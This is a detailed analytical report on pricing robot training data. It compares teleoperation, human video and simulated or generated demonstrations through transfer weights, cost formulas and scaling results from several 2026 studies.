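The tasks were easy, and some of the scoring was generous. In the RoboTryOn test, pouring counted as a success if the robot tilted the bottle over the cup, and brushing if the brush reached the marked area. In the humanoid test, a robot could score 75 out of 100 on one task by grasping a pack of tissues, turning and squatting, without putting the tissues in the bin. On the four tasks used to calculate RoboTryOn's weight, the two sources matched at a success rate of only 47%. Few buyers would accept that rate, and the weight at 95% could be very different.

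Most of the studies also used cameras set up specifically for the experiment. Lee and colleagues filmed with a still camera at the position of the robot's head camera. They say their models did not learn to handle footage from a moving camera, so the weight doesn't apply to the household and factory video priced earlier. Zeng and colleagues put a phone on the person's chest at roughly the height and angle of the robot's camera, and Zhou and colleagues tracked the hand with several calibrated cameras. HumanEgo allows free head movement, but its performance drops sharply without the stereo hand tracking in its special glasses.

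Each team was testing its own method and had more reason to improve the human-video side than the teleoperation side. The robotics company RLWRLD funded RoboTryOn, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company. The OpenArm's teleoperation result of 47.3% looks weak for picking up a bottle or a ball, since the same number of demonstrations gave 69.6% on the RB-Y1. With 50 videos for each of the eleven tasks and no teleoperation, the OpenArm scored 10 points above its teleoperation result on the four original tasks, while the RB-Y1 scored 9 points below its own. The weight would probably have been lower on the RB-Y1, but the team measured a curve only for the OpenArm.

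Better operators could also lower the weight. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an hour of data from inexperienced operators was worth about a third of an hour from experienced ones on one task. If a study's teleoperators were that much worse than a buyer's own, a measured weight of 1.0 would be about 0.33 for the buyer.

For some tasks, more video may not help. RoboTryOn's labels contain no force and aren't accurate enough for tight insertion, and HumanEgo's precision levels off at about a centimetre. If a task needs force data or finer precision, human video alone may never match teleoperation, which would leave the weight undefined.

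## Measuring what human video adds in pretraining

Pretraining on human video changes how much a model learns from robot demonstrations of a task, but the demonstrations are still needed. Four studies from 2026 found that thousands of extra hours of video usually improved the model, though the gain per hour generally shrank as the hours accumulated. In the largest study, by the company Dyna Robotics, the first 9,000 extra hours raised the average score by eight points, and it took the last 900,000 hours to raise it by another eight. Only one of the four studies compared equal hours of human video and robot data, and it measured prediction errors rather than success rates on a real robot.

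### Why the one-task procedure fails here

Lee and colleagues could add human video until its results matched those of teleoperation, because either source alone was enough to teach the robot the task. In pretraining experiments, researchers post-train every model on the same robot demonstrations and vary only the amount of human video used beforehand, so they can't calculate a ratio of human video to teleoperation.

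One alternative is the gain per added hour, which is the rise in success divided by the extra hours of video, with the robot data held fixed. It helps a buyer decide whether the next batch of video is worth the money, but it isn't a transfer weight because it doesn't include teleoperation hours.

A transfer weight requires a different measure, the robot hours saved at equal success. This is the reduction in the teleoperation that a model needs to reach a given success rate. Hernandez and colleagues measured the same kind of saving when they calculated how much Python code pretraining on English replaced. Because one pretrained model can serve many tasks, the savings add up:

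**Transfer weight = robot hours saved per task × number of tasks ÷ hours of human video**

If 20,000 hours of video saved 10 hours of teleoperation (an invented figure) on each new task, the weight would be 0.0005 for a model used for one task and 0.2 for a model used for 400. At the prices estimated earlier, Los Angeles video would break even at 400 tasks and Indian video at about 115, excluding the cost of training the model.

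### EgoScale's loss law

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained policies on first-person video from homes, shops and workshops. Their software estimated the camera's path and the position of 21 points on each hand, then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a 22-joint robot hand.

The team trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of this video. It then post-trained each on the same teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except rolling a shirt, which had 20. The average score on the real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

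These scores give partial credit. A robot that rolls up the shirt but never puts it in the basket gets 0.8, and one that grips a bottle and turns the cap three times without removing it gets 0.6, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean the robot completed 71% of its attempts.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in 2,000 videos that they had kept out of training. The lowest error, or loss, that each model reached followed this formula, where D is the amount of video:

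**L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)**

The formula fits the five results closely, with an R² of 0.9983 (1 would be a perfect fit). The paper gives D in hours, but the unit is presumably thousands of hours. Otherwise the loss would be negative above about 3,000 hours, and an average of squared errors can't be negative. With that unit, the formula gives a loss of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The choice of unit affects only the constant at the start of the formula, not how quickly the loss falls.

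Even with this correction, the line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then. That figure is approximate because the published coefficients are heavily rounded.

### The value of the next hour

A logarithmic law determines how quickly extra video loses value. Write the law as L = a − b × ln(D). Its derivative is

**dL/dD = −b ÷ D**

so one more hour lowers the loss by about b ÷ D. A team with twice as much video gets half as much from the next hour. At 20,000 hours, an extra hour is worth one-twentieth of what it was worth at 1,000.

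Each doubling, however, lowers the loss by the same amount, b × ln(2), or about 0.002. Doubling from 1,000 hours takes 1,000 more hours, while doubling from 10,000 takes 10,000 more. Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns" within the range they tested. That is true per doubling, but returns do diminish with each added hour, which is the unit buyers pay for.

The loss closely tracked the robot's scores across the five models. If the score also rises in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, each doubling adds about 9.5 points out of 100:

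| Hours of video already held | Points gained from the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,000 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 |

Between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, the average gain was 2.2 points per 1,000 hours. A buyer with 20,000 hours who used that average to value the next purchase would overestimate the gain by a factor of three. The score also can't follow the line indefinitely, because it would pass 100 at about 170,000 hours.

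### DYNA-2 and a million hours of video

Dyna Robotics, whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, tested 50 times as much video. It pretrained DYNA-2, a model announced in August, on over a million hours of first-person video and no robot data (Dyna Robotics, 2026). The model learns to predict both future video and future actions. The newsletter topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that the action labels come from hand tracking.

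Dyna's technical report describes four datasets with the same mix of sources, each containing all the video in the smaller ones. The company post-trained a model from each dataset on 14 tasks, using at most 10 hours of robot data per task. The average scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%.

| Increase in video | Hours added | Points gained | Points per 1,000 added hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 8 | 0.9 |
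| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 8 | 0.009 |

Under an exact logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in hours would have added 11 points, and the gain per hour would have fallen tenfold each time. The gain per hour did fall a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom row, but the improvement was less even than the law predicts, with about half of it coming between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

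One task accounts for most of the final gain. According to topicqueue, the robot never turned the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. If the average gives all 14 tasks equal weight, the lockbox contributed 6.4 of the last 8 points, and the other 13 tasks improved by about two points on average. At the estimated $20 per hour of Indian video, the additional 900,000 hours would cost $18 million.

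In the lockbox test, a team that stopped at 100,000 hours would have wrongly concluded that human video doesn't help a robot turn a key.

### Why a 4% fall in error can matter

Dyna's technical report also gives a law for the error in predicting movements in human video that the model hasn't seen, with D in hours:

**Error = 0.0691 × D^(−0.0184)**

Ten times as much video reduces the error by about 4% (10^−0.0184 ≈ 0.959), and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 12%. Across that thousandfold range, the average robot score rose from 20% to 53%.

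This relationship is a power law rather than a logarithmic one, but the value of the next hour again falls almost exactly as 1/D. The derivative is −0.0184 × error ÷ D, and the error hardly changes as D grows.

A small fall in average error can produce a much larger rise in success because a few imprecise movements can ruin an attempt. According to the technical report, the share of predictions within a tight tolerance rose by 51% between the smallest and largest datasets. This share reflects the precision a robot needs to turn a key better than average error does.

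The error on robot recordings matched the scores better. Dyna tested the pretrained models on recordings of 39 robot tasks before any robot training. Their error fell by 3% between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, 29% between 10,000 and 100,000, and 6% after that. The largest fall came in the same step as the largest rise in score.

In another test, Dyna kept the amount of video with action labels at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours without labels, from which the model learned only to predict future video. The error on robot recordings fell by about 65%, while the error on human video rose by about 4%. A buyer who judged the unlabeled video by the error on human video would have rejected it. The close match that Zheng and colleagues found between loss on human video and robot scores may therefore not hold for other kinds of models or training data.

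This result also matters for price, because labelling an hour of video by hand can cost more than all the other costs of that hour combined. But each additional hour of unlabelled video also helps less as the total grows. When Dyna started from 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced robot error by only 16%.

### How far to trust Dyna's results

Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and it has released no model, code or dataset, according to topicqueue. Outside researchers could repeat part of the error test, because 27 of its 39 tasks come from a public dataset, but the robot scores are harder to check.

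Dyna Robotics claims more in its announcement than its data support. A million hours gave the best result on only 9 of the 14 tasks, although the company says performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus". The headline rise in success from 20% to 80–90% comes from one manufacturing task, topicqueue notes, while the average across tasks reached 53%. The company also presents video as a way to avoid teleoperation, but every task still needed some robot data.

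JD, a Chinese retailer with a robotics laboratory, has reported a similar trend over a shorter range. Its JoyAI-RA 0.5 model kept improving as the amount of human video increased from roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours. This result is also self-reported.

### Human and robot data at equal hours

In a comparison that the other studies did not make, Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of data from several kinds of robot. They post-trained both on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, then measured how well each model predicted robot actions in test recordings of those 15 tasks and 25 others not seen in post-training.

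| Pretraining data | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The top row is calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. In both columns, the first 100 hours of human video reduced the loss more than the next 4,900 did.

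On familiar tasks, human video and robot data gave similar results. On new tasks, human video gave a 20% lower loss, while extra robot data barely helped. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human video, since robot data comes from scripted tasks in a limited number of laboratories.

The two datasets had equal hours, but the human video contained much more activity. In the 100-hour versions, the human video had about 45,000 separate recordings of movements, while the robot data had about 8,000.

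For familiar tasks, a logarithmic line through the two human-video results suggests that about 1,500 hours of human video would match 5,000 hours of robot data, a transfer weight of roughly 3 per hour. If the number of recordings per hour stayed the same at larger scale, those 1,500 hours would contain 675,000 recordings, compared with 400,000 in the robot data, and the weight per recording would be only about 0.6. As in the RoboTryOn test, human video's advantage over teleoperation comes from fitting more examples into an hour.

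That weight of 3 doesn't belong in the cost formula, because the formula counts hours of teleoperation on the buyer's own robot, while Ma and colleagues compared human video with pretraining data from a mixture of other robots. The estimate is also rough, because their logarithmic law fits the familiar tasks (R² = 0.86) less well than the new ones (R² = 0.94).

For new tasks, the weight is undefined because no tested amount of robot data matched even 100 hours of human video. The loss stayed near 0.025 however much robot data the team used. Human video might have done less well without careful selection. Ma and colleagues chose their 5,000 hours for variety from a collection of over 800,000 hours of first-person footage, while a shortage limited the robot data. Five thousand hours from a few production lines would probably help much less.

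The paper's abstract makes the advantage look larger than it is. In a sentence about models with the same amount of pretraining data, it reports a 24% lower loss and success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher, but those figures match the comparison with a model that had neither human nor robot pretraining. On a real robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the model without pretraining. The paper reports no real-robot trials for the model pretrained on robot data.

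### When more video doesn't help

The value of extra hours also depends on how a team labels them. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of action labels for the same video. One came from tracking the person's hands. The other two were latent actions, which a model infers from the images without tracking hands.

To produce a latent action, the model takes two nearby frames and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers (32 in the team's own version). A second part of the model must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers, so the numbers have to describe what moved. The policy first learns to predict these numbers from human video, and later switches to predicting real robot actions.

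All the policies then trained on the same 250 hours of data from the target robot and 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks. The table shows average success over 60 trials.

| Labels | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Latent actions (DreamDojo, an earlier system) | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Latent actions (LAPT-Scale) | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

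Pretraining on 5,000 hours of video with hand-motion labels did no better than using no video. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the tracking software made errors when the camera moved or an object hid the hand, and that the policy learned to reproduce those errors. Longer training on the robot data alone gave 53.3%, so the gains from latent actions didn't come only from extra computation.

The rise and fall with hand-motion labels comes entirely from the cup task, where success went from 50% to 100% and then to 40% as the amount of video increased. The average for the other two tasks was 62.5% at all three amounts. Each task had only 20 trials, and results can also vary between training runs, so the evidence that extra video did harm is weak. The evidence that it failed to help on the other two tasks is more consistent. With LAPT-Scale's labels, the average for those two tasks rose from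 60% to 72.5% and then to 90%.

Hand tracking can work at larger scale. EgoScale, DYNA-2 and the human-video model of Ma and colleagues all used labels derived from hand motion and kept improving up to or beyond 5,000 hours. But the details of the labels matter. When Zheng and colleagues used wrist motion without finger motion, their policy often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

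The hours in the LAPT-Scale table also understate how much video the method needs. The labelling model learned from 23,300 hours, even for the policy that learned from only 1,000. A buyer with only 1,000 hours in total might get much worse labels.

Filtering also removed most of the footage. The team excluded one 10,000-hour source because it lacked hand poses, and kept 5,100 of the remaining 13,300 hours, or 38%. Objectways reports a higher yield of half for household video. At 38%, a buyer needs about 2.6 hours of footage for each hour used to train the policy.

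Training the labelling model and applying it to the 5,100 hours took about 6,600 GPU-hours, or 1.3 per hour of video, compared with about 46 for RoboTryOn. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the labels would add about $4 to the price of each hour of video.

### Which results give a transfer weight

To calculate how many robot hours human video saves, a team would have to vary the amount of robot data as well as the video. It could post-train two models, one pretrained on human video and one not, on 10, 30, 100 and 300 robot demonstrations, then compare how many demonstrations each needs to reach the same success rate. None of the four studies did this.

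| Study | What changed | Result on a real robot | Transfer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | Hours of human video | About 32 points per tenfold increase | None |
| DYNA-2 | Hours of human video | 8 to 17 points per tenfold increase | None |
| LAPT-Scale | Hours and labels | 22 points from 1,000 to 5,000 hours, with its own labels | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Hours and source | No comparison with robot pretraining | About 3 per hour on familiar tasks, by loss only |

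The number of points gained depends on the tasks, the scoring and the amount of robot data, so a buyer can't safely apply one team's figures to another robot. Between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, the line fitted to EgoScale's results rises by about 32 points, while DYNA-2 gained 8.

The closest available estimate of hours saved comes from Simple AI's handheld pretraining. On the remote-control task, each hour of pretraining saved an estimated 0.002–0.004 hours of further handheld data collection, not teleoperation. The saving would be 0.2–0.4 hours if the model saved as much on each of 100 similar tasks.

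Pretraining can also help more than one kind of robot. Zheng and colleagues designed their labels for a hand with 22 joints, but the pretraining raised success by over 30 percentage points on two tasks for a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. A company with several kinds of robot could therefore divide the cost of the video among them, if it collects some data on each.

Human video is sometimes valuable only when combined with a little robot data. Zheng and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and post-training that used about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings, made in matching scenes. They then trained the model to fold a shirt using one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. The model with both earlier stages scored 0.88, while models missing either stage failed. They also cite work in which pretraining on varied data from many robots enabled a model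 to learn from human data.

In the shirt test, the robot succeeded when its training included both the 20,000 hours of video and the 54 hours of matched recordings, but failed when either was left out. A buyer who credited each dataset with the full improvement would count the same gain twice.

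## Pricing and testing simulated and generated demonstrations

A buyer of simulated data pays a fixed cost to set up each task, then pays for the GPU time to generate each demonstration. In one test, generated demonstrations that matched 50 teleoperated ones cost about $52, compared with $121 for teleoperation. The $121 includes supervision, rejected recordings and processing. If we count only the operator's time, at the US minimum wage, the 50 teleoperated demonstrations cost about $5, roughly a tenth of the cost of the generated ones.

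### Fixed and running costs

The fixed cost covers the simulated scene, its objects, and the written program or trained controller that moves the robot. The running cost covers the computing that turns each run into a demonstration.

| System | Fixed cost per task | Running cost per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| *DemoFoundry* | $9 for a language model to build the scene and write the program | $0.765 |
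| SUN (Wang and colleagues) | $6.95 of GPU time to train a controller | About $0.0005 |
| *Real2Sem2Real* | About $2 for one human video and 25 minutes of GPU time | About $0.003 |

The last row assumes $40 an hour for labour and $3 per GPU-hour. That GPU price is probably too high for the consumer graphics card the team used. SUN's figures use a GPU price of $0.51 an hour.

The average cost per demonstration falls as a buyer makes more of them for the same task. With DemoFoundry, one demonstration costs $9.77, but the average is $0.86 for 100 and $0.77 for 1,000.

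To replace R teleoperated demonstrations, a team needs R ÷ w generated ones, where w is the transfer weight per demonstration. With a fixed cost F and a running cost c, they cost F + c × R ÷ w. Teleoperation at a price of h per demonstration costs h × R. The two costs are equal when

**R = F ÷ (h − c ÷ w)**

Generation is cheaper above that number. If c ÷ w is higher than h, generation costs more however many demonstrations the buyer needs.

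### Why a simulated hour is a poor unit

A simulator that runs 1,000 copies of a kitchen for one hour produces 1,000 robot-hours, but all of them may show the same kitchen. The number of hours is a poor measure of what the data cost or how much a policy can learn from it.

The cost of an hour of demonstrations depends mostly on how the software makes the images. SUN produced about 247 minutes of successful robot motion per GPU-hour, so the compute for an hour of its data costs about $0.12. DemoFoundry repaints the simulated images from three cameras with a video model. That takes about 31 GPU-hours per hour of demonstration and costs $92, more than 700 times as much.

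Slow movement also inflates the total. In SUN's tests, successful human demonstrations lasted about three times as long as simulated ones, so an hour of human data contained about a third as many examples.

Extra hours may also add nothing new. *Real2Sem2Real* generated demonstrations of a robot placing one mug on one coffee machine, then tested the policy on several mugs and machines. The policy succeeded 36–38% of the time when trained on about 660 demonstrations, and did no better with 2,000. A buyer should therefore ask how many demonstrations, objects and scenes a dataset contains before asking about hours.

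### How DemoFoundry makes a demonstration

For each new task, DemoFoundry gives the language model GPT-6 Astra a photograph of the scene, a model of the robot, the camera positions and an instruction. The language model rebuilds the objects in a physics simulator and writes a program that performs the task. It then runs the program, corrects any errors and reruns it. In the reported runs, the whole process cost about $9 per task.

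The simulator runs the finished program repeatedly with the objects in different positions, logs the robot's exact actions, and keeps only the successful attempts. An image model then creates a realistic first frame for each camera, and a video model called the renderer makes the rest of the simulated video look like a real recording.

For a 30-second demonstration from three cameras, the price assumes:

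- 15 video segments × 45 seconds of GPU time = 675 seconds
- 3 first frames × 30 seconds = 90 seconds
- 20% overhead, for a total of 918 seconds, or 15.3 minutes
- 15.3 minutes at $3 an hour for an H100 = $0.765

These GPU times are assumptions, not measurements. The price also omits the computing for the simulation itself, which is probably small by comparison.

### Raw simulation, generated video and real data

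The team tested the data on a two-armed robot that the renderer's training data did not include. It used both π0.5, which starts with broad pretraining, and Diffusion Policy, which it trained from scratch. The robot had to put a can in a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder. Each policy had 30 trials per task, or 90 in total.

| Training demonstrations per task | π0.5 | Diffusion Policy |
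|---|---|---|
| 50 raw simulated | 27.8% | 12.2% |
| 50 generated | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| 50 real | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| 50 real + 100 raw simulated | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| 50 real + 100 generated | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The demonstrations in the first two rows contain the same robot motions and differ only in their images, so the more realistic images raised π0.5's success by 32 points. About half of that gain came from using a general video model as released, which brought success to 44.4%. The rest came from training that model further on matched pairs of real and simulated video.

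A common and cheaper remedy is to vary the colours, textures and lighting in the simulator so that the policy learns to ignore them, but this worked much less well here. On the can task, the team changed the bottle, the background or the lighting in ways the training data had covered. A policy trained on varied simulation succeeded in 17 of 90 trials, compared with 61 of 90 for one trained on generated video with similar variations.

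### The cost at equal success

The 50 generated demonstrations did almost as well as the 50 real ones, with 54 successes in 90 trials compared with 56. To find how many generated demonstrations would match the real ones exactly, we can use π0.5's results with different amounts of generated data:

| Generated demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|
| 25 | 42.2% |
| 50 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 77.8% |
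| 200 | 85.6% |

Linear interpolation between 50 and 100 puts the match at about 56 demonstrations, which gives a transfer weight of 50 ÷ 56, or 0.89. The costs per task are:

- Generated: $9 + 56 × $0.765 = about $52
- Teleoperated: 50 × $2.42 = $121

*DemoFoundry* gets the $2.42 by dividing $290 per usable hour, a figure it attributes to SVRC, by 120, the number of 30-second demonstrations in an hour. The generated data costs about $124 per useful hour at this scale. Spending the full $121 on generation would buy about 146 demonstrations, enough for a success rate of roughly 81% instead of 62%.

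The match is imprecise because, with 90 trials, the true success rate for the real data could be anywhere from 52% to 72%. Those rates correspond to about 39 and 84 generated demonstrations, which would cost $39 and $73. Doubling the assumed GPU time would raise the $52 cost to about $95. Generation is still cheaper than $121 in each of these cases.

### How the teleoperation price changes the ranking

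*Real2Sem2Real* reports 48 seconds of operator time per demonstration, which costs about $0.10 at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Fifty demonstrations then cost about $5, a tenth of the price of generating enough data to match them.

| Teleoperation price | Per demonstration | For 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 wage, 48 seconds | $0.10 | $5 |
| $40 wage, 48 seconds | $0.53 | $27 |
| Chinese quote, $117 per usable hour | $0.98 | $49 |
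| US labour estimate, $290 per usable hour | $2.42 | $121 |
| Full US price, $350 per usable hour | $2.92 | $146 |
| **56 generated demonstrations** | **$0.93** | **$52** |

The ranking reverses partly because the wage is low and partly because the price excludes the overheads in the $290 estimate. Even at $40 an hour, teleoperation is cheaper than generation if the price covers only the operator's time. The 48-second figure comes from simpler one-armed tasks, so two-armed demonstrations would probably take longer.

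Generation is cheaper at this scale if teleoperation costs more than about $1.04 per demonstration, or $124 per usable hour. An American company that has to hire, supervise and equip its operators would probably pay more than that, but a university laboratory whose students already have a robot might not.

A company that can buy at the Chinese quote would pay about the same for either source at 50 demonstrations. By the break-even formula, generation becomes cheaper above about 76 demonstrations per task if the weight stays at 0.89. Generation never becomes cheaper at either bare wage in the table, because its running cost alone is $0.86 for each teleoperated demonstration it replaces.

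### What it takes to build the renderer

The $52 figure applies only if the buyer already has a trained renderer. To train its renderer, the DemoFoundry team took recordings from four public robot datasets and had a language model rebuild them in simulation, pairing each real video with a simulated one. This produced 1,884 pairs, about 25 hours of video in total. In a test of this process, only 40% of the attempted recordings ended up with a close enough simulated match, even after three rounds of corrections.

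The paper gives no price for making these pairs or training the video model on them. If the work cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a buyer who saved $69 per task would need about 290 tasks to recover that cost. The renderer worked on a robot and scenes absent from its training data, so one company could reuse it for many tasks. The team plans to release the pairs, which would spare others part of the cost.

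Several of the paper's authors are affiliated with DexForce, which develops simulation software, and no outside group has published a replication. All three tasks involved rigid objects on a table.

### SUN's break-even dataset size

With SUN, a language model describes a task as a series of stages, such as lining up the gripper with a drawer handle and then pulling. A slow planning program tests this description in the simulator. SUN then trains a fast controller to imitate the successful runs and improves it by trial and error. Once trained, the controller generates demonstrations at almost no cost.

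Almost all of the fixed cost goes into this training. SUN used 123 GPU-hours over nine tasks, and less than two of those hours went to writing and checking the task descriptions. Each task took 13.6 GPU-hours on average, or $6.95 at $0.51 an hour, and individual tasks cost from $2.47 to $13.02.

Wang and colleagues compared this with people teleoperating a simulated robot at $7.25 an hour. SUN became cheaper after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task, with an average of 35. It took much longer to match a person's total output, an average of 513 demonstrations, because the person could keep collecting while the controller trained.

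These results imply that a person produced about 36 successful demonstrations an hour, at about $0.20 each. The low wage favours teleoperation. SUN would break even after about seven demonstrations at a wage of $40 an hour, and after about 72 at the Chinese wage of $3.50.

This break-even compares equal numbers of demonstrations, not equal success on a real robot. The team didn't train a policy on the human demonstrations, so a transfer weight can't be calculated from the results. Policies trained on 1,000 SUN demonstrations per task succeeded in 34% of 106 real-robot trials across six tasks. Some of the skill therefore transfers, but a few dozen teleoperated demonstrations on the real robot might have done better.

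When the running cost is this low, the exact weight has little effect on the break-even. By the formula, a weight of 0.1 would hardly change it, and a weight of 0.01 would raise it only from 35 to about 45 teleoperated demonstrations. A buyer needs to know whether more simulated data can raise the success rate to the required level. If the success rate levels off below that, the weight is undefined and the low price doesn't help.

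### Real2Sem2Real's many cheap demonstrations

*Real2Sem2Real* starts with one video of a person doing the task and a phone scan of the objects. Its software tracks the objects through the video and converts the person's grip into a gripper position. It then replaces the objects with similar ones made from photographs, such as other mugs and coffee machines, and adapts the motion to their shapes. A simulator produces about 2,000 demonstrations in two hours on one GPU, including time spent on failed attempts.

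The team trained π0.5 on this data and tested it on real robots. With 2,000 generated demonstrations, one robot arm placed a mug on a coffee machine in 45 of 50 trials. With 150 teleoperated demonstrations, it succeeded in 31 of 50.

About 1,320 generated demonstrations matched the best teleoperated policy. If that policy needed all 150 of its demonstrations, one generated demonstration was worth about 0.11 of a teleoperated one. This is only an eighth of DemoFoundry's weight, but the data is still much cheaper for the same result:

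| | 150 teleoperated demonstrations | 1,320 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| GPU time | None | 1.7 hours |
| Cost at a $40 wage | $80 | About $6 |
| Cost at a $7.25 wage | $14.50 | About $5 |

The GPU price is again $3 an hour. Unlike DemoFoundry's advantage, this one holds even when labor is priced at the minimum wage. The table omits a 30-minute robot setup that both methods need and the extra computing needed to train on the larger dataset. The team trained for 58,000 to 93,000 steps on generated data and 30,000 on teleoperated data. Training longer on the teleoperated data didn't improve the results.

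Much of the benefit came from the variety of objects. The generated data covered 16 mugs and nine coffee machines, while the teleoperators used four of each. The test included three mugs and three machines that the teleoperators had never used. A buyer whose robot only needs to handle one fixed pair of objects might therefore measure a different weight.

The drill task removes some of this difference, because both datasets covered the four drills used in the test. The generated data still matched or beat teleoperation there.

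### Adding simulation to real data

Most buyers would use simulated demonstrations to supplement real ones, not replace them. In the DemoFoundry test, adding 100 raw simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones produced one more success in 90 trials, a gain of 1.1 percentage points. Adding 100 generated demonstrations raised the success rate by 20 points for about $86.

The test included only one amount of real data, so the number of real demonstrations that would give the same gain has to be estimated from the curve for generated data. On that curve, the mixture's 82.2% corresponds to about 156 demonstrations, and the 50 real ones are worth about 56. The difference is about 100, the number of generated demonstrations added, so there is no sign that mixing made them more or less useful. If the curve for real data has the same shape, each added demonstration replaced about 0.89 of a real one.

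Raw simulation can be worth much more when another source supplies realistic images. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy on simulated robot demonstrations and human video together, then trained it on a small set of real robot demonstrations. The simulator supplied actions that the robot could perform, and the human video supplied real objects, lighting and backgrounds.

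In one experiment, the team gave each method eight hours of human collection time. The robot had to stack two bowls in scenes with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and lighting. Each policy had 20 trials.

| Real robot | Simulated | Human video | Success compared with real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 160 | 400 | 0 | +10 points |
| 80 | 0 | 400 | −5 points |
| 80 | 400 | 400 | +45 points |

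Adding 400 simulated demonstrations to real data alone raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, while adding the same demonstrations to a combination of real data and human video raised it by 50. In 20 trials, the 10-point gain is two more successes, which could easily be chance, and the 50-point gain is ten more.

Fang and colleagues didn't count simulation time towards the eight hours, because it ran in parallel and needed no operator. At the reported speed, 400 demonstrations take about 2.4 GPU-hours, or $7 at $3 an hour, so including it would hardly change the comparison. The eight hours also exclude the work of building the simulated tasks, which could matter more.

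Part of the simulation's value came from putting objects in more places. In another test, the real and human demonstrations covered only the inner part of a grid of positions. The policy trained without simulated data completed 37 percentage points less of the task at the outer positions than at the inner ones. Adding simulated data, which covered a wider area, recovered almost all of that loss.

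Pretraining also reduced the amount of real data the robot needed. After pretraining on 500 simulated and 500 human demonstrations, a policy trained on eight real demonstrations did as well as one trained on 160 real demonstrations alone. At the team's collection rates, about five hours of filming and three GPU-hours saved 7.6 hours of teleoperation. We can't calculate a separate weight for simulation because the saving came from both sources together. The 160-demonstration policy was also a modest baseline, succeeding at most 55% of the time.

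These policies learned from the three sources in sequence. When the team trained on all three at once, success fell from 75% (15 of 20 trials) to 55% (11 of 20). That difference could be chance, but a weight from one training order may not apply to another. The team tried only one mixture in joint training, so the result doesn't show how many simulated demonstrations replace a real one when the sources are trained together.

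### Why contact and soft objects lower the weight

The inaccurate physics that Goldberg warned about does more harm in some tasks than others. Small errors in friction or shape hardly matter when a robot places a can in a wide tray, but when it pushes a plug into a socket, they can make a motion succeed in the simulator that jams on the real robot.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid can, but describing a towel requires the positions of many points, and its folds depend on stiffness and friction, which are hard to measure. *Real2Sem2Real* handles only rigid objects.

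More realistic rendering can't correct these errors because it changes the policy's input images but not the robot's actions. Automatic checks may also miss them because they test for success in the same simulator. Generating more demonstrations then repeats the errors, and the weight can fall close to zero.

Realistic images can matter more than accurate contact in simulated demonstrations. *Real2Sem2Real* generated its mug demonstrations in two simulators. One has realistic images but simply moves the object with the gripper, while the other calculates contact but has plainer images. The first gave 90% success and the second gave 62%. The paper lists the first simulator's lack of contact as a limitation for tasks that depend on how hard the fingers press.

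## Combining price and transfer into one comparison

At American wages, the cheapest useful hour comes from demonstrations that a simulator and a video model generate together, at roughly $95–265. Human video filmed for one task costs about $330 and teleoperation about $350, while data from handheld grippers costs more than either. Below a wage of about $8 an hour, teleoperation becomes the cheapest. Everyday footage of people at work has the lowest purchase price, but it can't be ranked because the studies that used it didn't measure how many hours of teleoperation it replaces.

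### The combined table

All prices are based on an American wage of $40 an hour. For teleoperation, handheld grippers and video filmed for one task, the low price is based on 4% of recordings failing review, and the high price is based on people recording at half the expected pace. In the last price column, the number before a bracketed range combines the main price estimate with a middle value for the weight.

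| Method | Cost per usable hour | Transfer weight per hour | Cost per useful hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $280–650 | 1, by definition | $350 ($280–650) | Good for wages, thin for output over a full shift |
| Handheld gripper | $180–360 | 0.3–0.5 on four tasks, with the same gripper on the robot | $525 ($360–1,200) | Weak: one company, no curve for teleoperation |
| Glove or exoskeleton | | | | Tests at equal counts or equal time only |
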